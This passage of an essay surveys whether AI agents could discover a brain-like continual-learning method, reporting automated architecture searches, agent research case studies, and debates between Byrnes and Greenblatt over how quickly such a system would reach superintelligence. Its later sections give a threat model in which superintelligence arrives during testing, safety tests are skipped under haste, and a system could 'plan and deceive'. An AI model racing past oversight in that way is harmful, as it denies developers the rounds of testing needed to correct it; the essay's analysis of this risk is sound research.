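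A search for data efficiency alone could fix the amount of text at a very low level and let each candidate run without a time limit. The loop would hardly need to change. The trials might become expensive, however, if the better methods need more computation for each example.

Continual learning is harder to score. ASI-Arch and Genesys test each network after training ends, so a design that could keep learning would not score higher for it. To reward that ability, a search would have to give each candidate new material over a long period and keep testing its older skills. Each trial would take longer, and five minutes or six GPU hours may be too short to distinguish a good continual learner from a network that will start forgetting later.

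## Whether that search can find a different kind of learning system

None of the searches in the previous section produced a new paradigm, but most weren't meant to. Several obstacles lie between finding better variants and finding a system that learns in a different way. Some come from how people set up the searches, which would be fairly easy to change. Another, if Byrnes is right, is a limit of language models themselves.

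Byrnes predicts that even future language models will stay research tools, so results from today's agents can't settle the question. But they give some sense of where the difficulty lies.

### How far the discoveries depart from known designs

ASI-Arch mostly recombined human ideas, which was reasonable for improving DeltaNet. But such a search might stay near its starting point even after it has used up the good ideas there.

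This happened in a project that Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) describe in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*. One language-model agent worked as the sole researcher for about ten weeks and 2,400 GPU hours to design an image-recognition network. Image transformers normally compare different places in a picture, but the agent's network could compare only channels, the features that a network computes at each place. Safdar and Saadeldin picked this problem because the standard recipes don't fit it. In each experiment the agent proposed one change, wrote the code, ran it and recorded the result. It kept the change if accuracy improved and undid it otherwise.

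Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a small benchmark, rose from 69.7% to 96.6%. About four-fifths of the gain came from the first change, which added a feedforward layer to each attention block, a feature ordinary transformers already have. After 13 experiments progress nearly stopped. The agent kept proposing plausible adjustments, but only six of the next 29 experiments helped, by an average of 0.17 points. Progress resumed when people gave the agent access to the research literature and permission to make deeper changes to the code. The share of experiments that changed code rather than settings then rose from 5% to 76%. Safdar and Saadeldin conclude that even in this phase the agent was adapting ideas from published papers, and they compare it to a well-read research assistant.

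The last stage used ImageNet, a much harder benchmark, and 18 experiments produced two improvements totaling 0.26 points. After the larger improvement, the agent tried five small modifications of the same component, and all five failed. In its notes from this period, the agent repeatedly wrote that it needed to switch to a fundamentally different kind of operation.

Much of this caution probably came from the keep-or-undo rule. An agent that follows it cannot return to an earlier branch or combine two changes that fail separately but would work together. A person following the same rule would also look cautious. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest, but haven't tested, keeping several rival designs alive and requiring a new mechanism after a set number of experiments, regardless of its chance of success. Some of the caution seems to have come from the agent itself, because after a bold experiment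 failed, it made safe proposals for several turns even when the rules allowed another bold one. This evidence comes from a single run with no human researcher for comparison.

Letting a search write any program is easier than deciding where it should look. Byrnes notes that even fairly ambitious automated searches over learning algorithms have covered spaces of around 100 bits, or 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities. A short program of ten kilobytes takes up 80,000 bits. Most strings of that length are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible programs to search blindly.

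Language models are useful here because training on human code and papers makes them much more likely than a blind search to propose something that runs, and somewhat more likely to propose something that works. But the same training also pulls the search toward ideas people have already had. Nobody has yet found a good way to avoid that pull without losing the benefits.

### A score that a good learner would win

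Suppose one candidate scores 60% on a test after an hour of experience and 62% after a hundred hours, while another scores 20% after an hour and 90% after a hundred. A search that stops every trial after an hour will keep the first and discard the second, however many candidates it tries. Scoring by text prediction adds another bias, because it rewards a network for knowing a lot about text when training ends, and a person would do badly on that measure.

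Work on a quite different problem shows how much the score can matter. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, used language-model agents to look for better ways of solving 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which a solver must set many yes-or-no variables so that a long list of conditions all hold. A solver that looks fast with 100 variables may scale badly beyond 1,000, and testing every design on large puzzles takes too much computation. The solver they started from could handle 453 variables within the computing budget.

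Zhang and colleagues ran the same search with different scores. One was the share of puzzles solved at 320 variables, which they chose because they expected it to stop being informative. None of the 62 new designs found with it improved on 453 variables. Another score used results on smaller puzzles to predict the cost at 2,000 variables, and the search reached 2,560 variables in one run but only 640 in a second. The team also had agents write many scores and combined them by a weighted vote, with which the search reached 1,280. A vote limits the damage from any one bad score, though the team acknowledges that a majority of scores with the same flaw would outvote the rest.

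A search for a continual learner could score the learning curve instead of the end point, which is the equivalent of predicting the computation needed at 2,000 variables. Besides retesting old skills, the search could give each candidate a series of unfamiliar tasks, with few attempts at each and no resets, and measure how much experience each task takes and whether later tasks take less. It could then predict the rest of the curve from its slope in an early trial, with the same risk of error as in the 3-SAT runs.

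The test would also have to distinguish learning from copying. Byrnes suggests a way to do this in a related case, where researchers train a network on records of another program learning a game and then claim that the network has learned how to learn. He would cut the records off well before the program reaches its best play. If the network then surpasses all the play in the records, it has learned to learn, but if it levels off near where the records end, it has probably only learned the game.

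The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* sketches a scoring scheme of roughly the right kind. After each task, the model writes notes, and a fresh copy uses them to attempt another task. The reward is based on performance across the whole series, minus a penalty for long notes. As a rough guess, the essay suggests 89% similar tasks, 10% unrelated ones and 1% exact repeats, so that the model also learns when to ignore its notes. The essay proposes the scheme for language models with fixed weights and does not test it. The scheme would work just as well for candidates that change their weights.

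The main difficulty is that the most relevant tests are the hardest to run. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that current training methods need tasks that a system can attempt thousands of times from an identical start. Programming tasks can be repeated this way, but founding a company or running an election campaign can't, and the result may take years to arrive. These jobs are also the most relevant tests, because learning from scarce experience matters most in them.

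Games are the obvious compromise. Patel cites EfficientZero, a program that would probably beat a human novice if each had only two hours to learn a new Atari game. It does this by playing dozens of simulated games for each step of the real one. A search could, without great expense, score candidates on how well they play after a similarly limited amount of real experience. It might produce a specialist in games, but it would at least select for fast learning.

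### Gains that appear only in large runs

By one estimate, better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for that figure by removing improvements from a small modern transformer, both singly and together. All the changes they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They estimate that other known improvements contribute less than another tenfold, for a combined gain of less than 100-fold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

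Their explanation is that some improvements are worth more in larger runs. They describe an improvement by a function f(C), defined so that the new method, using computing C/f(C), does as well as the old method using C. Suppose that the avoidable part of the loss falls as C^(−α) under the old method and as C^(−α′) under the new one. Then

f(C) ∝ C^(1 − α/α′)

If the two exponents are equal, the advantage is the same at every size. If α′ is larger, the advantage grows with size, and in a small enough run the new method can look useless or even harmful.

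The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer needed 7.9 times less computing than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2017 computing budgets gives a factor of about 77. The other large gain came from a new rule for dividing a budget between a bigger network and more text. The two changes account for 88% of the gains the team could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. Much of that total rests on extrapolation from small networks.

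This is a problem for a search that runs only small trials, but perhaps a less serious one than it seems, because the transformer's steeper curve was already visible at small sizes. Every network in the comparison had fewer than 30 million weights, about the size of ASI-Arch's first-round candidates. A search could train each candidate at three or four small sizes and compare the slopes, which would take only modestly more compute and would have picked the transformer over the LSTM. The transformer in the test included later refinements, but removing them hardly changed its slope.

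A new kind of learner might be harder to recognise. Its first version would have poorly chosen settings, and a setting that hurts at a small scale can help at a larger one. In Safdar and Saadeldin's project, blending pairs of training images lowered the score by 0.68 points on the small benchmark and raised it by 0.77 on a larger one, although other details of the tests also changed. The agent carried its old settings over to the larger problem and didn't recheck them until people told it to. A brain-like learner's advantage may also grow more with the length of its experience than with the size of its network. In that case, the trials could use small networks but would have to be long.

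### Concepts that are missing from the training data

In March 2026 Byrnes argued that imitation cannot teach a language model to learn as people do over months and years. This is his main objection, and a better score and more computing would not answer it. His example is a program that learns the Atari game Breakout from scratch by adjusting its weights over a million steps. Engineers could train a transformer to predict the program's moves throughout this process and then freeze the transformer. It may well reproduce the play of a beginner or an expert, but Byrnes doubts that it would keep improving for another ten million moves, as the original program might.

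To imitate the other program, the transformer would have to work out, with fixed weights, what that program achieves through repeated weight changes that build on each other. An ideal imitator that could consider every possible program would manage this, but a real transformer can only represent what fits into a pass through its layers. According to Byrnes, the only practical way to get the result of millions of learning steps is to carry them out, and a system that does that is running the learning algorithm rather than imitating it.

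This argument does not by itself rule out a discovery. A language model might write the code for a learning algorithm that it could never imitate, just as engineers built AlphaZero without being able to play like it. Byrnes expects continual learning to arrive as ordinary code with explicit weight updates. But he doubts that language models can do the thinking needed to design that code if the thinking requires concepts absent from their training data.

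Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment. Engineers remove linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a language model's training data. After training the model, they put linear algebra textbooks into its context window and ask it hard questions that the books do not answer directly. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail. The ideas of linear algebra (matrices, bases, rank, eigenvectors) are so connected that almost any sentence in the textbooks explains one unfamiliar idea through another. For each token it writes, the model has one pass through a fixed number of layers to make sense of these ideas. It then starts on the next token with the same weights and the same difficulty.

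A student with the same books would need weeks, but her brain would change as she worked, and sentences that had been gibberish would become clear. Her notes would then help her because she would understand them. On the first day, the same notes would have helped her little more than another textbook.

Nobody has run the experiment, which would be difficult because traces of linear algebra turn up all over science and programming. As indirect evidence, Byrnes points to the billions of dollars companies spend each year on training data, and to reports from some people working on very unusual problems that language models fall back on familiar concepts. The spending is weak evidence, since companies would want good data under almost any theory of how the models work. The reports are more relevant, but the models they describe keep changing.

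One reader replied to Byrnes that written reasoning gets around the limit on layers, because whatever the last layer works out can become a token that the first layer then uses. A model could write itself an explanation of matrices and draw on it when it reached eigenvectors. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations that suit its own early layers. Byrnes answered that such reasoning only makes the textbook longer, and that no textbook can explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a network that doesn't already know about matrices. The reader ended up finding the idea somewhat less plausible but didn't abandon it, and agreed that current models are bad at this sort of learning.

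Another commenter agreed with Byrnes but wondered about a small design change that would let the first layer access what the last layer had computed for the previous token. This would pass on far more information than a single written token can. If that change were enough, the limit would apply more to today's transformers than to language models in general.

The same reader's second reply, which matters more for this scenario, is that AI research may not need anything like a new linear algebra. Statistics, deep learning and reinforcement learning already have well-developed concepts, and a great deal of progress could come from using them. They might also be enough for a new paradigm. The transformer was largely a new arrangement of parts that researchers already knew, including attention, and Byrnes himself describes brain-like AGI in textbook terms, with a world model, a value function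 and prediction errors. A model with fixed weights could plausibly find the new paradigm if all that is missing is a clever arrangement of those parts. If the paradigm requires a theory of the cortex unlike anything in the literature, Byrnes's argument applies fully.

Language models might also stop having fixed weights. Patel describes on-policy self-distillation, which trains the original model to make the predictions it would make with a whole week's work in its context window. This moves the week's lessons into the weights without needing an outside score. Byrnes grants that such a loop would count as real continual learning, but he does not believe that a closed group of language models could use it to develop and absorb useful new concepts. When a reader pointed to a recent success in mathematics, he replied that software had checked the proofs, a check that human mathematicians never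 needed, but he left the question open.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* takes the opposite view, that notes and files will be enough for most practical purposes. Its example is a model with a context window of a million tokens, half of it free for notes. The model completes ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each, so the space lasts 50 days. By then a new model is due, which inherits the notes and condenses them. But in this scheme the notes only carry information, and gains in intelligence come from the next model. Patel compares relying on notes to teaching the saxophone by having each beginner try it once and write advice for the next beginner.

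But the essay's point about the next model weakens Byrnes's case. He asks what language models could achieve if people sealed them off for the equivalent of a hundred years. A real AI company would keep training new models, and each could learn what agents had written about a new concept, as under gradual change. Research would then advance in steps of a few months, which is slow compared with how fast machines work but not slow for scientific research.

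### What agents did with an open question

Most tests of AI research use tasks with a score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two case studies without one. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 was given the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was trained on. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and separate funds for GPUs to produce a paper. The human researchers then graded the agent's papers.

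They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, including repairing crashing GPU machines and running hundreds of experiments. Their opening ideas were also good, and resembled those the human authors had started with. The agents went wrong when the ideas ran into difficulty. The agent on the personas question had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours based on small tests, and spent much of its remaining time writing a paper that claimed no such method could work.

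Extra resources probably wouldn't have helped, since both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. They also received criticism from AI reviewers, who found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A repeat of the second study with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software went similarly, except that this agent spent its whole budget in just over two days.

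This pattern would be especially harmful in a search for a new paradigm. A radically different learning method will almost certainly do badly at first, and someone has to judge whether the idea is wrong or the test was too weak. The agents in these studies kept concluding that the idea was wrong. They also tried their most ambitious ideas first, and after rejecting those too quickly, they had only the dullest ones left.

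Two case studies are a small basis for a general claim. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own solutions in mind. Members of the core team disclose that they have publicly doubted that runaway self-improvement is near. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's Fable 5 because the company had restricted the model's abilities in frontier AI research, and they plan further studies with stronger models. They also acknowledge that faster AI progress may not depend on open-ended research of this kind. That is quite possible if the goal is better language models, since an agent can work to raise a known score, but it is less plausible for a new paradigm because people would first have to work out what the score should be.

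If the AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts as a reward to train agents to do better research. But both papers were poor, so the studies cannot show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

### Clues from brains

A search could also use what neuroscientists know. The brain already contains a learning method of the required kind, and neuroscientists have described parts of it in more papers than any one person can read. Language models are good at using such a literature. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo et al., 2024) tested this with pairs of abstracts from recent studies, one real and one with altered results. Language models picked the real one about 81% of the time and human experts about 63%.

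Explaining how the cortex learns takes much more than choosing between two possible results, which a model can do by picking up regularities across thousands of papers without a theory to explain them. Castro and colleagues came closer to theory in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (2025). They had a language model write and repeatedly revise short programs that predict how people, rats and fruit flies choose between options that give rewards at different rates. For each species, the best programs predicted the choices more accurately than the best models scientists had designed by hand.

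These programs are learning rules that a person can read, and the search scored them on their fit to real animals, which avoids the bias of text-prediction loss. But the tasks were very simple. A rat choosing between two levers uses only a little of what its brain can do, and many different learning methods would produce similar choices. A search would need data on much richer learning, and probably on what neurons do during it, to identify the method that lets people learn a trade or a science. Better use of existing data might eliminate some of the dozens of conflicting theories of the cortex. But it's equally possible that the decisive experiments haven't been done, and a language model can't make experiments on live animals go faster.

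### How long the wait might be

Even without a clear view of the missing idea, we can estimate how often such ideas come along. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander notes that nine years have passed since the transformer, so he expects an advance of that size in about nine more, with a 25% chance of one within three. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he estimates 16 years, with a 25% chance within five.

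His numbers fit a simple formula. If T years have passed since the last such advance, the chance of another within t years is

P = t / (T + t)

The formula assumes that the present is a random point in the gap between two advances, so the fraction of the gap already behind us, T/(T + remaining years), is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The remaining wait is shorter than t when that fraction exceeds T/(T + t), which has probability 1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t). For the transformer and three years, this gives 3/12, or 25%. For deep learning and five years, it gives 5/21, or about 24%.

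AI labour would raise the chance by adding research effort. If research from now on proceeds at g times its average rate over the past T years, the next t years count as gt years, and the chance becomes gt/(T + gt). The table shows the results for normal and tripled effort. Its last row uses another date from Alexander's list of landmarks, though he makes no estimate from it.

| Last advance of similar size | Years since | Within 3 years | Within 10 years | Within 3 years, triple effort | Within 10 years, triple effort |
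|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 25% | 53% | 50% | 77% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16% | 38% | 36% | 65% |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 5% | 14% | 13% | 34% |

The choice of row matters as much as the amount of effort. The transformer is a poor comparison for a paradigm change because it kept the existing way of learning from text. Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks and probably deep learning, which favours the first two rows. A method that replaced gradient descent might belong in the third. The formula can't determine which row is right, and its only information about AI is one date.

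Tripled effort may not triple the rate of discovery either. Alexander observes that fields usually gain researchers as they age while the time between advances stays about the same, presumably because the remaining ideas are harder to find. But he expects the recent growth in AI research, and later the work of AI systems themselves, to more than offset this effect, so he treats his estimate as an upper limit on the wait. Whether it is one depends on what the added researchers and AI systems work on. A thousand agents that each make small changes to the current best design would add a lot of effort to improving transformers but very little to replacing them. Alexander also expects the leading companies to avoid risky alternatives for as long as making language models larger keeps improving them.

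The estimate also covers a discovery by anyone. More AI labour would shorten the wait even in Byrnes's scenario, where a human researcher has the idea.

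## How quickly the new system would overtake the old one

Once someone has found a better learning method, the time between the first signs that the new system matters and superintelligence limits how much testing and repair developers can do. If they need three months to test a system, trace a fault to its cause, change the training and train again, they could complete eight rounds in two years, two in six months and none in two weeks. Developers learned much of what they know about making language models behave from rounds like these, with systems too weak to do great harm.

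Estimates of how long the new system would take to overtake the old one range from almost no time to about a decade. People who expect it to be quick often disagree about why.

### Effort and difficulty

The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a simple relation in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it, or how much effort each step takes. Bostrom meant the relation qualitatively, since neither quantity has an agreed unit, but a rough version uses person-years of research. If crossing a gap takes W person-years and the equivalent of E researchers work on it, the time is

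T = W / E

The time can be short because E is huge or because W is small. In the scenario *AI 2027*, E is huge. By Byrnes's account, the scenario puts the work between early signs of AGI and superintelligence at millions of person-years, which AI systems finish quickly because there are so many of them. That many workers may be plausible. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that one leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The estimate assumes AI systems that match experts at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's.

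Byrnes expects the second route. He thinks AI currently uses the wrong method, and that improvement will be easy once someone has the right one. A million researchers would finish a million person-years of work in a year, the same time thirty researchers would need for thirty person-years. The two routes can therefore take equally long, but the first needs enormous data centres, while the second needs only a small team.

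If language-model systems make the discovery, both routes could apply at once, because an automated workforce would already exist when the easy method was found. Byrnes's estimates don't rely on such a workforce, so they may be too slow in this respect.

### Byrnes's case for a short gap

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, guesses that the new kind of AI will reach superintelligence after 0 to 30 person-years of research, over at most about two calendar years. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden jump from unimpressive to superintelligent AI.) He counts from when the new AI first does something that looks like a real step towards AGI, such as helping with AI research or opening up a large market. He thinks most of the hard work comes before that point, and he tends to say the new paradigm is probably 5 to 25 years away.

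Until the clock starts, he expects the field to look like probabilistic programming does today. That approach does best on a few benchmarks and has some enthusiastic supporters, but most people ignore it. Language models can already do so much that a rival approach will get little attention until it does something they can't. On this account, by the time most people notice the new system, it will already have surpassed language models in some respect.

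Byrnes expects little work after that mainly because a brain-like system has to reach human-level understanding without imitating people, as AlphaZero did in chess. Imitation gave language models a quick start, but it is less clear how they get far beyond what people have written. Byrnes thinks a method that can reach human level without imitation will keep improving with more training and a trivial amount of extra research. Every obstacle to superintelligence he can imagine would also have kept the system from becoming relevant in the first place.

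Byrnes also sees many easy ways to improve on a human-level brain. Developers could give the system more neurons, run it faster, make it more curious, or copy it and merge what the copies learn. One objection is that developers would already have used these advantages to make up for weaknesses elsewhere, leaving nothing to add at human level. Byrnes answers that some obstacle would then have to let the system do impressive things but keep it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one. If researchers did get stuck, they could consult some 100,000 papers about the details of the brain, which he expects to become much more useful once people understand the broad outline.

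He thinks one gaming GPU might be enough to train a human-level system from scratch, with less than a thousandth of the computing that went into language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a thousandth of that is about 2 × 10²². His guess rests on his views about what the brain computes, which he defends elsewhere. A commenter on the post estimates that a human brain performs roughly 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, 15 times as much, which would cost about $200,000. By either figure, training would be cheap for any AI company and for many other people whom regulators would find hard to monitor.

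Cheap training also removes a reason to release early versions. The developers would not need revenue to pay for chips, and an engineer could accomplish more by improving the system than by turning it into a product. Byrnes therefore expects superintelligence to arrive while the developers are still testing, perhaps before they have used the system much even within their own company. It would still have gaps in its knowledge. If it had never come across cryptocurrency, for example, it might spend a day reading and trying out code, and then understand the subject better than any human expert.

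People could choose to go slowly, but Byrnes thinks this would require one group with a large lead, excellent secrecy and the willingness to use up that lead on testing. Even then, he expects a delay of months rather than years.

None of this depends on the new AI improving itself. Byrnes expects that to happen as well, but he thinks it would only shorten the last part of an already short period, because by the time the new system is excellent at AI research, the same competence will have made it excellent at nearly everything else.

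### Weak versions come first

The longest reply to the post is by a researcher another participant calls Ryan, almost certainly Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Greenblatt agrees that there is plenty of room above human level, and his argument allows for a new paradigm, but he expects its first versions to be weak and inefficient. Developers would run them on very large clusters and might combine them with language models, so the new method would partly blend into existing trends. He thinks that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

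He also names the kind of obstacle Byrnes couldn't think of. An early version might already beat people at some tasks but need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime to match top experts. Making it as efficient as the brain would take a lot of research. Until then, progress would depend on how fast the company could add chips, or how fast the world could make them.

In later work on the history of language models, which he referenced in a July 2026 addition to his original post, Byrnes says the usual story that many small improvements added up to a huge gain in efficiency is somewhat misleading. He thinks that whatever truth it has comes from language models' heavy use of data and computing, which a brain-like system wouldn't share. That would weaken Greenblatt's obstacle, but only if the first working version already needs little data and computing, which is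 rarely true of early versions of a technology.

Greenblatt argues that a simple learning method in the brain would not guarantee a short gap, which seems right. He says someone could explain the core of a modern language model in a guide of about 30 pages, yet getting from that core idea to today's systems took many years of research. He also thinks the brain looks far more complex than a language model, which Byrnes disputes.

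A second critic argues that the brain's method probably consists of many innovations that each help on their own, because evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful. If there were 20, a developer who had found some of them might have an AGI that is extremely expensive to run, or one about as capable as an unskilled worker, and would still have to find the rest. Byrnes doesn't deny that brain-like AI will work badly before it works well. But he expects a system with important parts missing to do nothing that language models can't already do, in which case the period he is estimating wouldn't have begun.

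Another commenter points out that engineers may not find the parts in the order evolution did. Someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place, even though the engine's inventors started from simpler engines that worked. Rat brains may also already contain all the fundamental ideas. If so, evolution then took a long time to supply a bigger brain with blood and protect it from cancer, whereas an engineer can change one number and buy more GPUs.

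Much of this dispute is about when to start counting. Byrnes counts from the point where the new system does something that language models can't, while his critics also consider the weaker systems before it. Those weaker systems could be available for safety researchers to study for years. But Byrnes denies that researchers would have long to work with a system strong enough to resemble the dangerous one. Lessons from a toy learner may help, but they are a poor substitute for tests on a system that can plan and deceive.

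He also doubts that a middle stage would make the last step safe. Even if mediocre AGIs spread around the world for five years, he expects a much better system to outcompete all of them when it arrives. More stages would help only if every step were small, which would require more stages than he finds plausible.

### Whether hybrids would slow things down

Mixing the new method with language models would make early versions useful sooner, and so lengthen the period between useful and superhuman systems. Greenblatt thinks human brains would probably perform better if someone could modify them to train on 10²⁶ operations' worth of the best available text. He also argues that imitation can produce more than repetition, since language models that train on random code get better at many other things.

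Byrnes expects a mixture of the new method and imitation to be no better than a language model, and probably worse, because he thinks imitation would get in the new method's way. Such a system wouldn't change his estimate, because the period he is estimating would not have started. He also doubts that developers could add parts of the brain's design to language models. He thinks the cortex's learning method is the part that matters. Researchers already know about most of the other parts, such as temporal-difference learning, and use them where they help.

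This answer leaves out hybrids whose parts have different strengths. A language model could supply knowledge and write the code, while a mediocre brain-like learner slowly got better at one company's work. Together they might do a job that neither could do alone, and attract a lot of attention and money, even though the learner was nowhere near superintelligence. The period Byrnes estimates would then start earlier and last longer.

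The history of computer Go partly supports both Byrnes and Greenblatt. Byrnes compares language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, which played respectably but well below the best humans, and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt accepts the comparison for the sake of argument, but says it implies that language models will first do a substantial share of human work, and that the new method will then pass the best humans over a year or two with vast computing resources. That is closer to what would happen if language-model systems made the discovery than if a small team in a basement did, because the systems doing most AI research would probably belong to a company with very large clusters.

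### Thirty person-years among a thousand researchers

Simple arithmetic shows how much an automated workforce could shorten Byrnes's estimate. Take his upper figure of 30 person-years and share it among AI systems equivalent to 1,000 researchers:

30 / 1,000 = 0.03 years, or about 11 days

That calculation assumes everyone can work at the same time. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence, because each step depends on the one before, the time becomes

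T = 30s + 30(1 − s)/1,000

| Share of work in sequence | Time with 1,000 researchers |
|---|---|
| None | 11 days |
| 1% | 4 months |
| 10% | 3 years |

The sequential share matters far more than the size of the workforce. If 1% of the work is sequential, increasing the number of researchers from 1,000 to 10,000 saves only ten days. Speeding up the researchers helps more than adding to them, since AI researchers that did everything ten times as fast as people would cut the three years in the last row to less than four months.

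Some steps don't speed up when the researchers think faster, and training is the clearest example. Byrnes expects the new system to go from random weights to adult human level in perhaps a couple of weeks, because it would learn at least 100 times as fast as a person. At exactly 100 times, 20 years of growing up would take 73 days; finishing in two weeks would require learning about 520 times as fast. If the developers need five full training runs, each depending on the results of the last, training would take ten weeks at the faster speed and a year at the slower one, both much longer than the 11 days of research.

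Byrnes expects developers to shorten training early on, since nobody would wait out a year-long run if a few months of engineering could speed it up. He also doesn't rule out a single run that takes a system from too weak to matter to superintelligent. But developers may still need long trials to find out how well a continual learner keeps learning.

A thousand researchers may also duplicate one another's work or lack enough good ideas to test at once. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a report on this problem by Phil Trammell for Epoch AI, a research institute. According to its title, limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after AI has taken over research. Safety tests also have sequential steps, and a developer in a hurry can skip them.

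### From a skilled human to far beyond the best

Greenblatt also tries to measure how much extra computing separates a skilled human level from a strongly superhuman one. He measures skill in standard deviations above the median player. In a normal distribution, a player at 2 is better than about 98% of players. With between 100,000 and a million Go players in the world, the best is at about 4.5. Greenblatt counts 2 as skilled and 7.5 as strongly superhuman, a gap of 5.5 standard deviations.

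Greenblatt notes that a version of AlphaGo Zero went from roughly the level of the world's thousandth-best player to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40 of one training run. It gained about 1.9 standard deviations with less than three times the computing, or around 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase. He warns that comparing two moments in the same run can make progress look too fast, so he estimates 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase. For AI in general, at the point where it matches top humans, he expects about 1.2.

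If a tenfold increase in computing brings a gain of g standard deviations, covering the distance takes 10^(5.5/g) times as much computing. The table also gives the waiting time at two rates of growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and that better algorithms cut the computing needed for pretraining to a third each year. Together these are equivalent to roughly a tenfold increase in computing a year. All the results in the table are calculated from these figures.

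| Gain per tenfold computing | Extra computing needed | Wait with chip growth alone | Wait with chips and algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 24 times | 2.7 years | 1.4 years |
| 2 standard deviations | 560 times | 5.3 years | 2.8 years |
| 1.2 standard deviations | 38,000 times | 8.8 years | 4.6 years |

These waits apply only if the first skilled version already needs all the computing its developer has. If Byrnes is right that training would take little computing, the first version would take about 2 × 10²² operations to train, and a company capable of 10²⁶ could train the next one with 5,000 times as much. Without any new chips, that would immediately cover the first two rows and 4.4 of the 5.5 standard deviations in the third.

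The length of the handoff depends more on how much computing the first good version needs than on how quickly it improves. If that version needs a lot of computing, as in Greenblatt's scenario, the handoff takes years even at the fastest rate of improvement in the table, while the low requirement in Byrnes's scenario makes the handoff short even at a slow rate. Nobody can measure how much computing the system needs before it exists.

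The comparison with Go is loose, because research has no score as clear as a game's. It also isn't obvious what 7.5 standard deviations above the median would mean for running a business or doing science. But a much more efficient start would shorten the wait in those fields too, provided the company could also supply enough experience to learn from.

### Feedback in AI research

Two papers from September 2026 examine the other route, in which AI labour speeds up AI research. They are also relevant to how hard the predecessor will be to overtake, since it may be improving quickly when the successor appears.

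Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or more computing. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI then finds better algorithms. They describe each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if

(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI capability) > 1

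The return to research is the long-run percentage improvement in algorithms for each 1% increase in research effort. If it were 1.5, the product of the other two terms would have to exceed two-thirds.

They apply this to current AI using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that the loop needs AI to make AI research at least 15% more productive for each additional point. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, the figure has been about 9% since coding agents launched. The loop therefore seems to have about three-fifths of the strength it needs, though it has been getting stronger. The team calls this a rough calculation, and engineers' impressions of their own productivity are not very reliable.

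Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, focus on what would happen after full automation. They use r to measure the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1, because the difficulty of finding new ideas then grows faster than the AI workforce. They cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else interfered, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

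This doesn't contradict the finding that the loop is currently too weak, because people still do a lot of the research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also starts from full automation of software research. With a further 5% of the work in other sectors automated, its simple simulation reaches runaway growth (a singularity) within six years.

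Chan and colleagues consider several possible obstacles. Experiments may need more computing power as models grow, data may run short, AI may be unable to do some tasks, and training runs can take three months or more. They find the evidence on computing power mixed. The limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

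Most of these obstacles would shrink if the successor were as Byrnes describes it. Its experiments would take little computing power, it would need little data, and its training might take only weeks. If the early versions use computing power as inefficiently as Greenblatt expects, a shortage of it could limit the successor as much as it limits language models, or more.

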